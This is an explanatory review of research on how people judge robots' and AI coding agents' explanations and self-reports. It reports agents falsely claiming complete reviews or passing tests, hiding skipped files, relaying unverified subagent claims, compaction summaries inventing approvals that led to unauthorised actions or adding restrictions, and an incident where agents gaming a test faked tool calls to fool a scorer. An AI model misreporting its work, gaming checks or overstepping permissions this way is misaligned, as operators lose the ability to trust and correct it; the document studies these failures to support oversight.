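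Both kinds of explanation could reveal an error. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up a hostile conversation. Participants who saw the sensor readings could notice the conflict, and the others saw a lower reported confidence.

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), by the same researchers, added a version that reported the chemical sensor and camera but not the microphone. The two papers share most of their data, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other. The added version is still informative because it showed people what the camera had detected but gave them no way to tell when the camera was wrong.

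Wang and colleagues report how often participants followed the robot and how often they made the correct decision, but not correct acceptance and correct rejection separately. Both can be estimated from the averages. Let *e* be the share of the robot's verdicts that were wrong, *c* the share that participants followed, and *d* the share of their decisions that were correct. Every verdict they followed was either right or wrong, and every correct decision either followed a right verdict or rejected a wrong one. Subtracting *d* from *c* removes the right verdicts they followed, and leaves the wrong verdicts they followed minus the wrong verdicts they rejected. Those two groups add up to *e*, so:

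wrong verdicts followed, as a share of all verdicts = (*e* + *c* − *d*)/2

In the scenario, 16.7% of the robot's verdicts were wrong. The last two columns below use that figure for every group working with the faulty robot. They are rough estimates, because participants who died repeated some buildings, and the share of errors may have differed between groups.

| Explanation from the faulty robot | Trust (1 to 7) | Correct decisions | Missions completed | Right verdicts accepted (estimate) | Wrong verdicts rejected (estimate) |
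|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 72% | 52% | 78% | 43% |
| Chemical sensor and camera | 4.28 | 74% | 43% | 81% | 41% |
| Chemical sensor, camera and microphone | 6.07 | 87% | 94% | 91% | 66% |
| Confidence | 6.15 | 92% | 97% | 96% | 72% |

People who received the confidence level or all three readings seem to have got better at both accepting right verdicts and rejecting wrong ones. Following every verdict would have produced about 83% correct decisions. Both groups did better than that, so they must have been able to tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent. The group without explanations did worse than 83%, but this may not reflect poor judgement, since wearing the gear unnecessarily wasted a minute and going without it could be fatal.

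The explanations made calibration worse by the common test of whether a more reliable system gets more trust. Without explanations, participants gave the perfect robot a trust rating about two points higher than the faulty one (6.39 against 4.31). With confidence levels, they rated the two almost equally (6.18 against 6.15), although the faulty one was still wrong about one time in six. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. A faulty robot is a better partner if it gives some sign of when it is wrong, and a single rating of its ability may combine the quality of its verdicts with the usefulness of its reports.

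Participants who received only a confidence level also felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage contains no information about that process. They could have used the confidence level to decide when to wear the gear, but not to work out that the camera needed repair.

Explanations from the perfect robot made no significant difference to trust or decisions. The researchers excluded 18 of their 220 participants for incomplete data, all of them from groups that received explanations. If those 18 were less patient or less careful than the rest, excluding them would make the explanations look more helpful than they were.

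### How much should an explanation contain?

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues compared styles of explanation for underwater vehicles in *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), using MIRIAM's answers to "why" and "why not" questions. They varied the explanations' soundness and completeness. In their usage, a sound explanation gives the detailed reason rather than a simplified one, and a complete explanation includes all the possible reasons rather than only the most likely. Suppose an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling upwards. The answer "It is getting a GPS fix" is less sound than "It is getting a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the quality of the data." Either answer becomes more complete if MIRIAM adds that the vehicle may be moving to a safe depth.

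Twenty-one people who worked on software for underwater vehicles were split into three groups of seven, and each group was given a different style of answer. Each person watched three recorded missions and rated how much the answers had improved their understanding. At the end, they rated their trust.

| Style of answer | Rated understanding (1 to 7) | Rated trust |
|---|---|---|
| All possible reasons, briefly | 5.9 | 72% |
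| All possible reasons, in detail | 5.3 | 77% |
| One reason, in detail | 5.0 | 68% |

The only statistically significant result was that understanding was higher with brief, complete answers, so the trust figures don't reliably show a ranking. An earlier study of song recommendations found that detailed, complete explanations worked best, but its users needed no special knowledge. Professionals may already know why a vehicle needs a GPS fix and find the extra detail distracting.

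Completeness also helps with calibration, because a list of possible reasons shows the operator that the explanation is uncertain. In one of the recorded missions, the most likely reason changed as more data arrived. People given only one reason would have seen MIRIAM replace it with another, while the others already knew of both. However, the experiment measured only how much people thought they had learned and did not test whether they were right.

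*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023) tested whether people could correctly identify a robot's faults. Participants recruited online watched videos of a simulated inspection robot failing its mission in five ways. They identified the fault and said how confident they were, then did both again after reading the robot's explanation. The researchers analysed 238 sets of responses.

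There were five kinds of explanation. One restated the robot's goal, another stated only that the robot couldn't continue, and a third added the circumstances, such as low battery power. The other two also described what the robot had done before it stopped, one with the circumstances and one without. Restating the goal changed people's accuracy and confidence very little, which suggests that stating intent adds little once the attempt has failed. Explanations that included the circumstances made people more accurate and more confident.

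The most worrying result came from explanations that described the robot's earlier actions but not the circumstances. People became significantly more confident in their diagnosis, while their accuracy fell slightly but not significantly. An account such as "I set off, slowed down and stopped" leaves out the cause of the stop, though the sequence makes it seem informative. A coding agent's list of the files it opened and the commands it ran could give the programmer the same misplaced confidence.

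The gain in accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because an explanation that mentions low power nearly gives away the answer, and all the explanations were true. The experiment therefore shows that people believed true explanations, but not that they would have rejected false ones. If the robot had wrongly reported low power, believing it would have made them less accurate. Robb and colleagues also conclude that explanations help rebuild trust after an error, but they measured trust only once, after all the missions, so they didn't observe it fall and recover.

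### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) rejects the common assumption that explanations help users trust AI by the right amount. It cites an experiment in which people took an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they "preferred and trusted the least". It also describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led readers to defer to its recommendations even when those were wrong.

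A system that can write a convincing explanation for good work can often write one for bad work, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on its reports. Suppose a programmer is 70% confident in a repair, and the agent gives a plausible explanation for 90% of its good repairs and 80% of its bad ones. Reading a plausible explanation should raise her confidence only to 72%. If her confidence rises to 90%, the writing has persuaded her more than the evidence justifies.

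Explanations seem to help when they give the reader something to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, acknowledges that plausible but incorrect reasons can manipulate trust. But it cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which showing where and why an AI might fail improved people's decisions about relying on it more than generic explanations did. The faulty robot's explanations fit this pattern. They didn't help when they reported only the camera's reading, but they did help when they added a microphone reading that could contradict it.

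Suppose the agent adds that its repair assumes the database stores every refund in pence. The programmer can check this in the database in a minute. If the assumption holds for 95% of good repairs and 30% of bad ones, finding that it holds should raise her confidence in the repair from 70% to 88%, and finding that it doesn't should lower it to 14%. The added sentence is useful because it leads her to evidence outside the report, so it helps only if she checks.

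Stating uncertainty works in a similar way, if people use it. In the question-answering study, the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. An honest "60% confident" may therefore help little when it accompanies a persuasive argument for the answer.

### What reviews of transparency have found

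Studies of transparency cover so many kinds of display that their average results are hard to interpret. A review by DST Group, part of Australia's defence department, found only five studies that had varied the level of transparency and measured effects such as operators' performance. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi's 2023 meta-analysis of ten studies, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance*, did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average.

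Transparency may still have an effect, because ten studies may be too few to detect a modest benefit, and an average can hide large differences between explanations. Wang and colleagues would have found a much smaller benefit if they had combined the version without the microphone with the two versions that helped, and an even smaller one if they had also included the robot that never made mistakes.

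Better performance also doesn't imply better calibration. An operator can perform better because a display saves her time, without becoming any better at judging the system. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) set out to review the three outcomes in their title for safety-critical work, and trust was not one of them.

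*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) measured how accurately people used an automated aid, which is closer to calibration. Greater transparency improved this accuracy and raised trust. Feedback intended to calibrate participants' trust did not improve accuracy or strengthen the effect of transparency.

### Learning what an explanation is worth

Participants in several of these experiments could compare explanations with what happened. The students searching for camouflaged soldiers saw the aid make errors, the drivers experienced the malfunction, and the robot's partners found out by going inside whether each building was safe. Over 24 buildings, a partner who received confidence levels could learn, for instance, that verdicts below 75% were risky.

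Participants in Robb and colleagues' procedure never learned the right diagnosis, so someone who misunderstood an explanation could repeat the mistake in every video, with growing confidence. The professionals who watched the underwater missions did see MIRIAM confirm some of its answers later, but the confirmation came from the same program as the original explanation.

An operator who never learns the outcomes can't tell how accurate a stated confidence level is. If a coding agent reports 78% confidence in each of 50 repairs, about 39 should succeed. A programmer who discovers that only 25 did can start treating "78%" as about 50%. Without that information, she can't make this correction, and the good results with the robot's confidence levels may not apply to her.

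Without a record of outcomes, a report is easier to judge when it contains conflicting evidence. Participants could tell that a hostile conversation inside a "safe" building was a bad sign even if they had never seen the robot fail. Similarly, if the agent reports that all the tests passed but that a trial refund of £10 paid out £12, the programmer immediately has a reason to hold back the release. A report with no conflict is harder to judge because the agent may have found nothing wrong or may have left out the trial refund.

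## How accurate are the reports AI agents write about their own work?

Coding agents report only a small part of what they do, and in one demanding test, agents that left a review unfinished usually didn't say so. Researchers found this by comparing the agents' reports with logs of their actions. The programmer could check the six lines she got about the refund system against the log too, but that would take much of the time she meant to save.

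### How an agent comes to write its report

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it, often called a harness. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request in a set format, such as to open a file or run a command, the harness carries it out and adds the output to the text the model reads next. Each request is a tool call, and a four-hour job can involve hundreds of them. The job ends when the model writes a message with no tool call, and that message is the report.

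The harness records every call, but the model writes its report as it writes everything else, by continuing the text in front of it. Unless someone has added a check, nothing compares the report with the log. If the harness returns "3 failed" after a test run, that result is part of the text the model continues, but the model could still write "all tests passed". It could also write that without having run any tests.

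Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that researchers studying trust in automation had always assumed a designed display, not an account written by the system itself.

### How much of the work does a report mention?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, mostly through Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model split each final message into separate claims. Simple rules then matched claims that named a file or command to an action in the log, and a language model handled most of the others.

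Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 90.6%. Recoverability measures how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. A model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. The researchers compared this list with the log using *F*1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls if the list includes extra types or misses some. The average score was 0.20.

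Both results mostly reflect how short the reports are. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Each claim can match at most one action, so a four-claim report on 59 actions must omit at least 93% of them, however good it is. If the agent edited one file ten times and reports that it edited the file, one edit counts as mentioned and nine as omitted.

Recoverability has much the same problem. If a list has *r* items, the log has *n* actions and *m* of them match, then *F*1 = 2*m*/(*r* + *n*). On a log of 59 actions, a perfectly accurate list of four items would score 8/63, or about 0.13, close to the study's median of 0.14. The limit isn't strict, because a single claim can imply several actions, but one would expect an accurate short report to score near 0.14. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich noticed this problem with another of their measures and changed that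 formula, but they kept *F*1 for recoverability.

Neither measure shows whether a report is true. Recoverability counts types of action, so a report of a test run gets credit for one command if the agent ran any command. The measures also don't distinguish details the programmer needs from details she doesn't. A report could omit the three disabled tests even if it mentions 90% of the agent's actions, and a report that mentions only 9% could include everything that would affect her decision.

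The paper is also inconsistent about whether less complete reports accompany poor work. According to the abstract, neither omission nor recoverability depended on whether the session later needed human correction. In the results, however, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's lines, after adjusting for session and report length. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one action in a typical session, and developers change code for many reasons besides errors. The results include no direct comparison of recoverability with later correction. Recoverability was unrelated to how far the agent departed from its plan, and departure from the plan was unrelated to later correction, but recoverability and correction could still be related.

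### Do reports drift back towards the plan?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. If that is right, a programmer who checks the report against the plan will tend to find a match in the cases where the agent did something else.

To measure this, they turned the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* into sequences of action types. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, even if other steps come in between. The two measures are:

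divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*)/|*P*|

repair = LCS(*R*, *P*)/|*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*)/|*R*|

Suppose the agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file and edits it twice. It skipped one of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3. If its report still lists all three planned steps, all three match the plan but only two match the log, so repair is 1/3. A positive repair value means that the report fits the plan better than it fits the work.

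Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). Median repair was negative in sessions where the agent had followed its plan exactly and positive in those where it had departed furthest.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. When an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log. Repair can therefore be positive only in sessions with some divergence between plan and log.

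The positive values at high divergence need another explanation. Drifting reports could produce them, but so could the way the researchers classified actions. They classified plans and reports by their wording, but tool calls by the tool and command. In one of their published examples, searches through test files count as "execute", apparently because the agent ran them as commands, although the definition of "read" includes searching. Suppose an agent says it will search the tests, searches them with a command and reports that it searched them. The plan and the report would probably count as "read" and the log as "execute". Divergence and repair would then both be 1, the highest possible value, even though the agent did what it said and reported it truthfully. Until someone counts such cases, the drift is plausible but not established.

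### Checking claims against the log

The study's method failed to measure reliably how many of an agent's claims are false, which is what the programmer would most like to know. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim that the rules couldn't classify. The researchers then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model found support for 67% of them and the researchers for 36%. Their verdicts agreed in only 56% of cases, not much better than chance. In 37 cases only the model found support, and in 7 only the researchers did.

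Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35% unsupported claims. The hand check doesn't provide a general rate either, because the researchers checked only claims that the rules couldn't match, and they sampled from each verdict category instead of at random from all claims.

One report stated that all tests had passed, but the only commands in the log were searches through the test files. Another stated that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but according to the log it had only viewed them. A third stated that the agent had committed a merge, which matched the log. A claim without support in the log may still be true, for instance if the tests passed in an earlier session. About a third of all the claims concerned outcomes, such as a fixed bug. These are often the claims an operator most needs to check,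 but they can seldom be confirmed directly from a list of actions.

### Agents that skip files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review a set of files and compared what the agents reported with what they had opened. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. In two, the agent works with documents, either turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The other three are reviews of code for a billing service, a payments service and a company's cloud infrastructure. Every tested model can take in all the files for a task at once. The instructions put no pressure on the agent to hide anything and included a request to state how it had scoped its review.

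Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool output. This standard is generous, and 17.8% of the runs that met it for every file had read less than half of the lines. Even so, 774 runs (67.9%) left at least one file untouched.

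A language model then compared each agent's final message and written review with the list of untouched files. It found that the agent admitted the gap in 152 of the 774 incomplete runs, didn't mention it in 213, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading. In the terms used here, the 409 explicit claims are overclaims because the agent's own log contradicts them. The 213 reports that don't mention the gap are false success reports to the extent that they imply a finished review.

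The models' reports were misleading in different ways. The last column of this table, calculated from the others, shows the chance that an agent that reported no gaps had touched every file.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review | Every file touched, given no admitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 52.0% |
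| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 22.7% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 22.5% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% | 37.0% |

### What a report without an admitted gap is worth

The bottom row shows how little an operator learns from such a report. Before reading it, she should put the chance that the agent touched every file at 32.1%. Of the 1,140 reports, 988 mentioned no gap, and 366 of those came from complete runs. A report that mentions no gap should raise her estimate only to 37.0%. In the earlier formula for the value of a success report, *a* is 1 and *q* is 0.80, so the report multiplies the odds of full coverage by only 1.24.

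This calculation assumes that agents never reported a gap after touching every file. Smyth and colleagues didn't sort the complete runs by what their reports disclosed, and an agent that had skimmed a file might have said so. If some did, the true figure is below 37.0%.

An explicit claim of completeness is worth somewhat more, but not enough to rely on. There were 409 false claims, so even if all 366 complete runs had made one, at most 47% of the claims would have been true. An admitted gap is far more useful, because the operator learns from it that the review is unfinished and often where to look.

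An operator would do better with figures for her own agent than with the average across agents. Opus 5 reported a gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs and GPT-5.6-luna in 3 of 78, so a report that mentions no gap is stronger evidence of complete work when it comes from Opus 5. Such a report should raise her estimate that the work is complete from 39% to 52% for Opus 5, but only from 22% to 22.7% for GPT-5.6-luna, which hardly justifies the time spent reading it.

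### What the false claims concealed

Skipping a file does no harm if the file contains nothing important, so Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task to measure the harm. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that touched every file. The paper's discussion describes this ratio as the relative likelihood of missing at least one defect, but it was calculated from the share of defects missed rather than the share of runs that missed any.

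Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had seen all the lines needed to recognise it, and 1.8% of the time if they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of defects, a higher rate than those that didn't, but the comparison is uneven because admissions were especially common in the proof review, where defects were harder to spot. An operator who received a report admitting a gap at least knew not to treat the review as finished.

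Even the runs in which the agent went through every file missed about a third of the defects. An agent's report that it went through all the files, even if true, is therefore weak evidence that it read them carefully.

### Reports built on other reports

Some agents hand parts of a job to subagents, which do the work separately and report back. The main agent then sees a summary instead of the work itself, much as the programmer does. Smyth and colleagues ran a further 1,200 reviews with six models, requiring subagents in half of the reviews and forbidding them in the other half.

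Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews overall. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the main agent's report didn't disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher than when they worked alone. The increase doesn't show that delegation makes an agent less candid, because subagents turned some incomplete reviews into complete ones, and the gaps in the remaining incomplete reviews may have been the hardest for the main agent to notice.

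### Why these figures are not a general rate

Smyth and colleagues warn against generalising from their finding that four in five reports on unfinished work were misleading. They chose large collections of files with nested folders and scattered evidence, partly because real projects look like that and partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. A test designed to bring out a fault gives a poor estimate of how common the fault is. They also repeated only five tasks, 20 times each, which gives a good picture of those tasks but much weaker evidence about others.

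The researchers also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the tasks unusually hard for Anthropic's models. Many jobs don't require an agent to read everything. The agent that repaired the refund system had no reason to open every file in the shop, so the most common failure in OverclaimBench might not have occurred there.

The row for Opus 5 may not apply to its successor either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes gains in coding and in long professional tasks.

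### False reports that developers noticed

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. A language model extracted candidate cases and then discarded those without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

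Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of these episodes, or roughly 3,640. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that this was false. In more than a quarter of the inaccurate reports, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, and in some it claimed to have met a condition that it had visibly failed to meet.

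The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports. If each of these episodes had occurred in a different session, they would have affected about 18% of sessions. The true share of sessions with a false report could be lower, because some sessions contained several episodes, or higher, because the method finds only false reports that a developer noticed and objected to in the chat. If a developer believes a false report and releases the code, the session looks like a success.

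Tang and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The growth was significant overall but not within either kind of session they studied, code-editor or command-line. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.7% of command-line episodes and 20.4% of code-editor episodes, and command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months, so the changing mix may explain part of the rise. The total number of episodes per developer message fell over the same period, so false reports may not have become more frequent.

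The agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3% of the few episodes with a visible resolution. But the study looked for cases in which a developer pushed back, so it would have missed most of those in which the agent caught its own mistake first.

These results are not independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, because both studies use SWE-chat, a public collection of command-line sessions. It supplied all of the sessions in one study and more than a quarter of those in the other. The developers who contributed sessions had agreed to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

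### Summaries that agents write for themselves

Agents also write summaries that operators may never read. When a long job produces more text than a model can take in at once, many systems have the model summarize its progress, delete most of the earlier text and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. An error in the summary can affect the rest of the work and the final report.

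Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether such summaries invent rules. Each task was an artificial office or coding job with a ledger of the agent's permissions. After compaction, the next stage of the agent had only the summary to work from. Two AI readers compared suspicious summaries with the ledger and the record of approvals.

| Error in the summary | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
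|---|---|---|
| A restriction that didn't exist | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| A permission that didn't exist | 0.1% | 1.3% |

These rates come from fresh tasks with two small open models and are probably too low. The AI readers saw only the summaries that a simple filter had flagged, and the people who rechecked a sample found more errors than the AI readers had.

In one task, a colleague approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. Some summaries omitted the withdrawal or described the approval as still in force, subject to a condition. The successor agent renamed the folder in 8 of 12 runs. When Chu reran it from the same point with the false sentences replaced by harmless filler, it renamed the folder in 1 of 12.

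With results pooled across tasks, the same replacement reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, while replacing other sentences made no difference. Successors that kept the full history took no unauthorised actions. But Chu decided to pool these runs after seeing the results. A later set of 48 runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11, which could be due to chance. The evidence on invented restrictions is even weaker, because the main planned test found no reliable effect on what the successor did.

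Such errors are rare, but they matter to the operator because they can carry over into the final report. If a summary wrongly records an approval, the report may state that the agent had permission, and nothing left in the model's context will contradict it. The original log will show the error if the harness kept a copy.

### What the developers report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their cards, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Both companies therefore treat false reports as a known fault. Their scores would be most useful to an operator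 if the tests resembled her own work, but a company can't arrange that for every customer.

According to OpenAI, an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions because, during training, graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models failed to disclose the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so this doesn't show that the training had no effect. A model might also learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped halfway through a possible one.

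OpenAI's figures on compaction summaries, which Chu describes, also come from training. OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. It says that better grading lowered the rate in later runs. Figures from training don't show how often the released products do this, because those products may behave better or worse.

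In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt gives his impression, as a user outside the companies, that agents oversell their work. He reports that some people find the problem milder in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He adds that the way he uses agents probably makes the problem more common and more visible, because he often gives them very difficult tasks or tasks whose results are hard to check.

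OverclaimBench found Codex's reports more accurate than Claude Code's only when undisclosed gaps were ignored. When their reviews were incomplete, the three GPT models in Codex explicitly claimed full coverage 48% of the time, compared with 65% for the three Claude models in Claude Code. When reports that failed to disclose gaps are also counted, the rates rise to 94% for the GPT models and 73% for the Claude models. Operators most concerned about explicit false claims would prefer the GPT models, while those who rely on the agent to disclose gaps would prefer the Claude models.

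Comparing a report with a log can't catch every kind of overselling. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that says the model overestimates how novel minor variations on existing work are. An agent with this flaw could describe every step of a research project correctly and still mislead its operator about whether the result was worth having.

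### Inaccuracy is not intent

Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim by comparing a statement with the agent's own records, and they deliberately leave out intent, so none of the rates above measures lying. They likewise use "misleading" to describe what a report would lead a reader to believe, whatever the cause.

An agent can write a false report without intending to deceive. It may pass on a subagent's mistake or rely on a faulty summary of its own earlier work. Some of the invented restrictions in Chu's study seem to have started with a vague sentence in the agents' original instructions, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence specifying where such requirements come from, unsupported restrictions on new tasks fell from 1.8% of summaries to 0.3%. The new wording would not have changed any motive to mislead.

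Training may also have taught a model to end its reports as if the job were finished, without teaching it to check whether it is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest something similar about the unsupported claims they examined, writing that these described an outcome "the agent may well have believed it reached". Smyth and colleagues discuss such explanations but didn't test them.

Stronger evidence of concealment comes from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the test's scorer to inspect the transcripts and had tried out ways of tampering with them, so carelessness doesn't explain the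 faked calls.

Honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods both make an agent more likely to report success after a failure, so they have the same immediate effect for the programmer deciding whether to release the refund code. But she should expect them in different places. Careless errors are likely in long, tedious jobs, including ones she could easily check. An agent that conceals its failures would do so mainly where it expects nobody to look, so the reports she had checked would make the rest seem more accurate than they are.

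## How do people judge an agent's work from its report?

People who judge an agent's work from its own account often accept wrong answers, and a clearer account can make them surer of those answers without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from three small studies. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with such agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two.

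The participants had far more information than the programmer with her six lines. Magentic-UI displays a trace containing the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The trace is partly an action log and partly a report, because software takes the screenshots but the agent writes most of the text.

### What people missed in the full trace

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once. It had to order a Hawaiian pizza, list the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding runs that ended in technical errors or ran out of time, the person and agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve.

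In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent stated in its trace that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The participant had checked the work against another statement from the same agent instead of looking at the cart.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none got the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they returned to it after doing something else.

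### Three shorter summaries

The second study tested three ways of shortening the trace. Participants imagined that they were returning to a finished job, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers prepared the summaries by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order.
- The citation summary was a short text that justified the answer and outlined the process, with underlined phrases linked to screenshots.
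- The specification left out most of the process. It listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, marked as met or not, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum membership needn't cover guests.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
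| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the ranking is less clear than it looks. Each summary was also tested on different tasks, and the flowchart tasks may have had harder errors. People who used the specification went back to the full trace more often, which may explain the extra time and some of the extra accuracy.

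### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Looking at the process did expose some errors. For example, one participant rejected an answer because the agent had skipped a required check on whether a reviewer had a child.

But readers can spot a missing step in an outline more easily than a badly executed one. For the aquarium, a sensible agent would open the website, find the prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes. That outline looks the same whether the agent read the youth price or made it up. A reasonable process is therefore weak evidence of a correct answer when the agent plans well but reads web pages carelessly. Some participants were also reassured because they would have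 taken the same steps themselves, but this shows only that the method could work, not that the agent carried it out properly.

The mere presence of evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of", but that evidence couldn't help with a criterion the participant hadn't thought of.

### A faster interface, with more misplaced confidence

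For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half the answers in each set were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

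The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' *g*. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results are spread), then reduces the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the original interface and 230 with the new one. Dividing the 41-second difference by a standard deviation of about 62 gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The paper reports this as −0.65 because the time fell.

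Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a *g* of 0.18. The published averages imply the counts in the first two rows of this table:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

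People caught exactly as many errors with either interface, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers. With the new interface, they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (*g* = 0.85). With the original interface, they were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so low confidence was a useful warning. That difference disappeared with the new interface, so their confidence no longer helped distinguish right from wrong among the answers they accepted.

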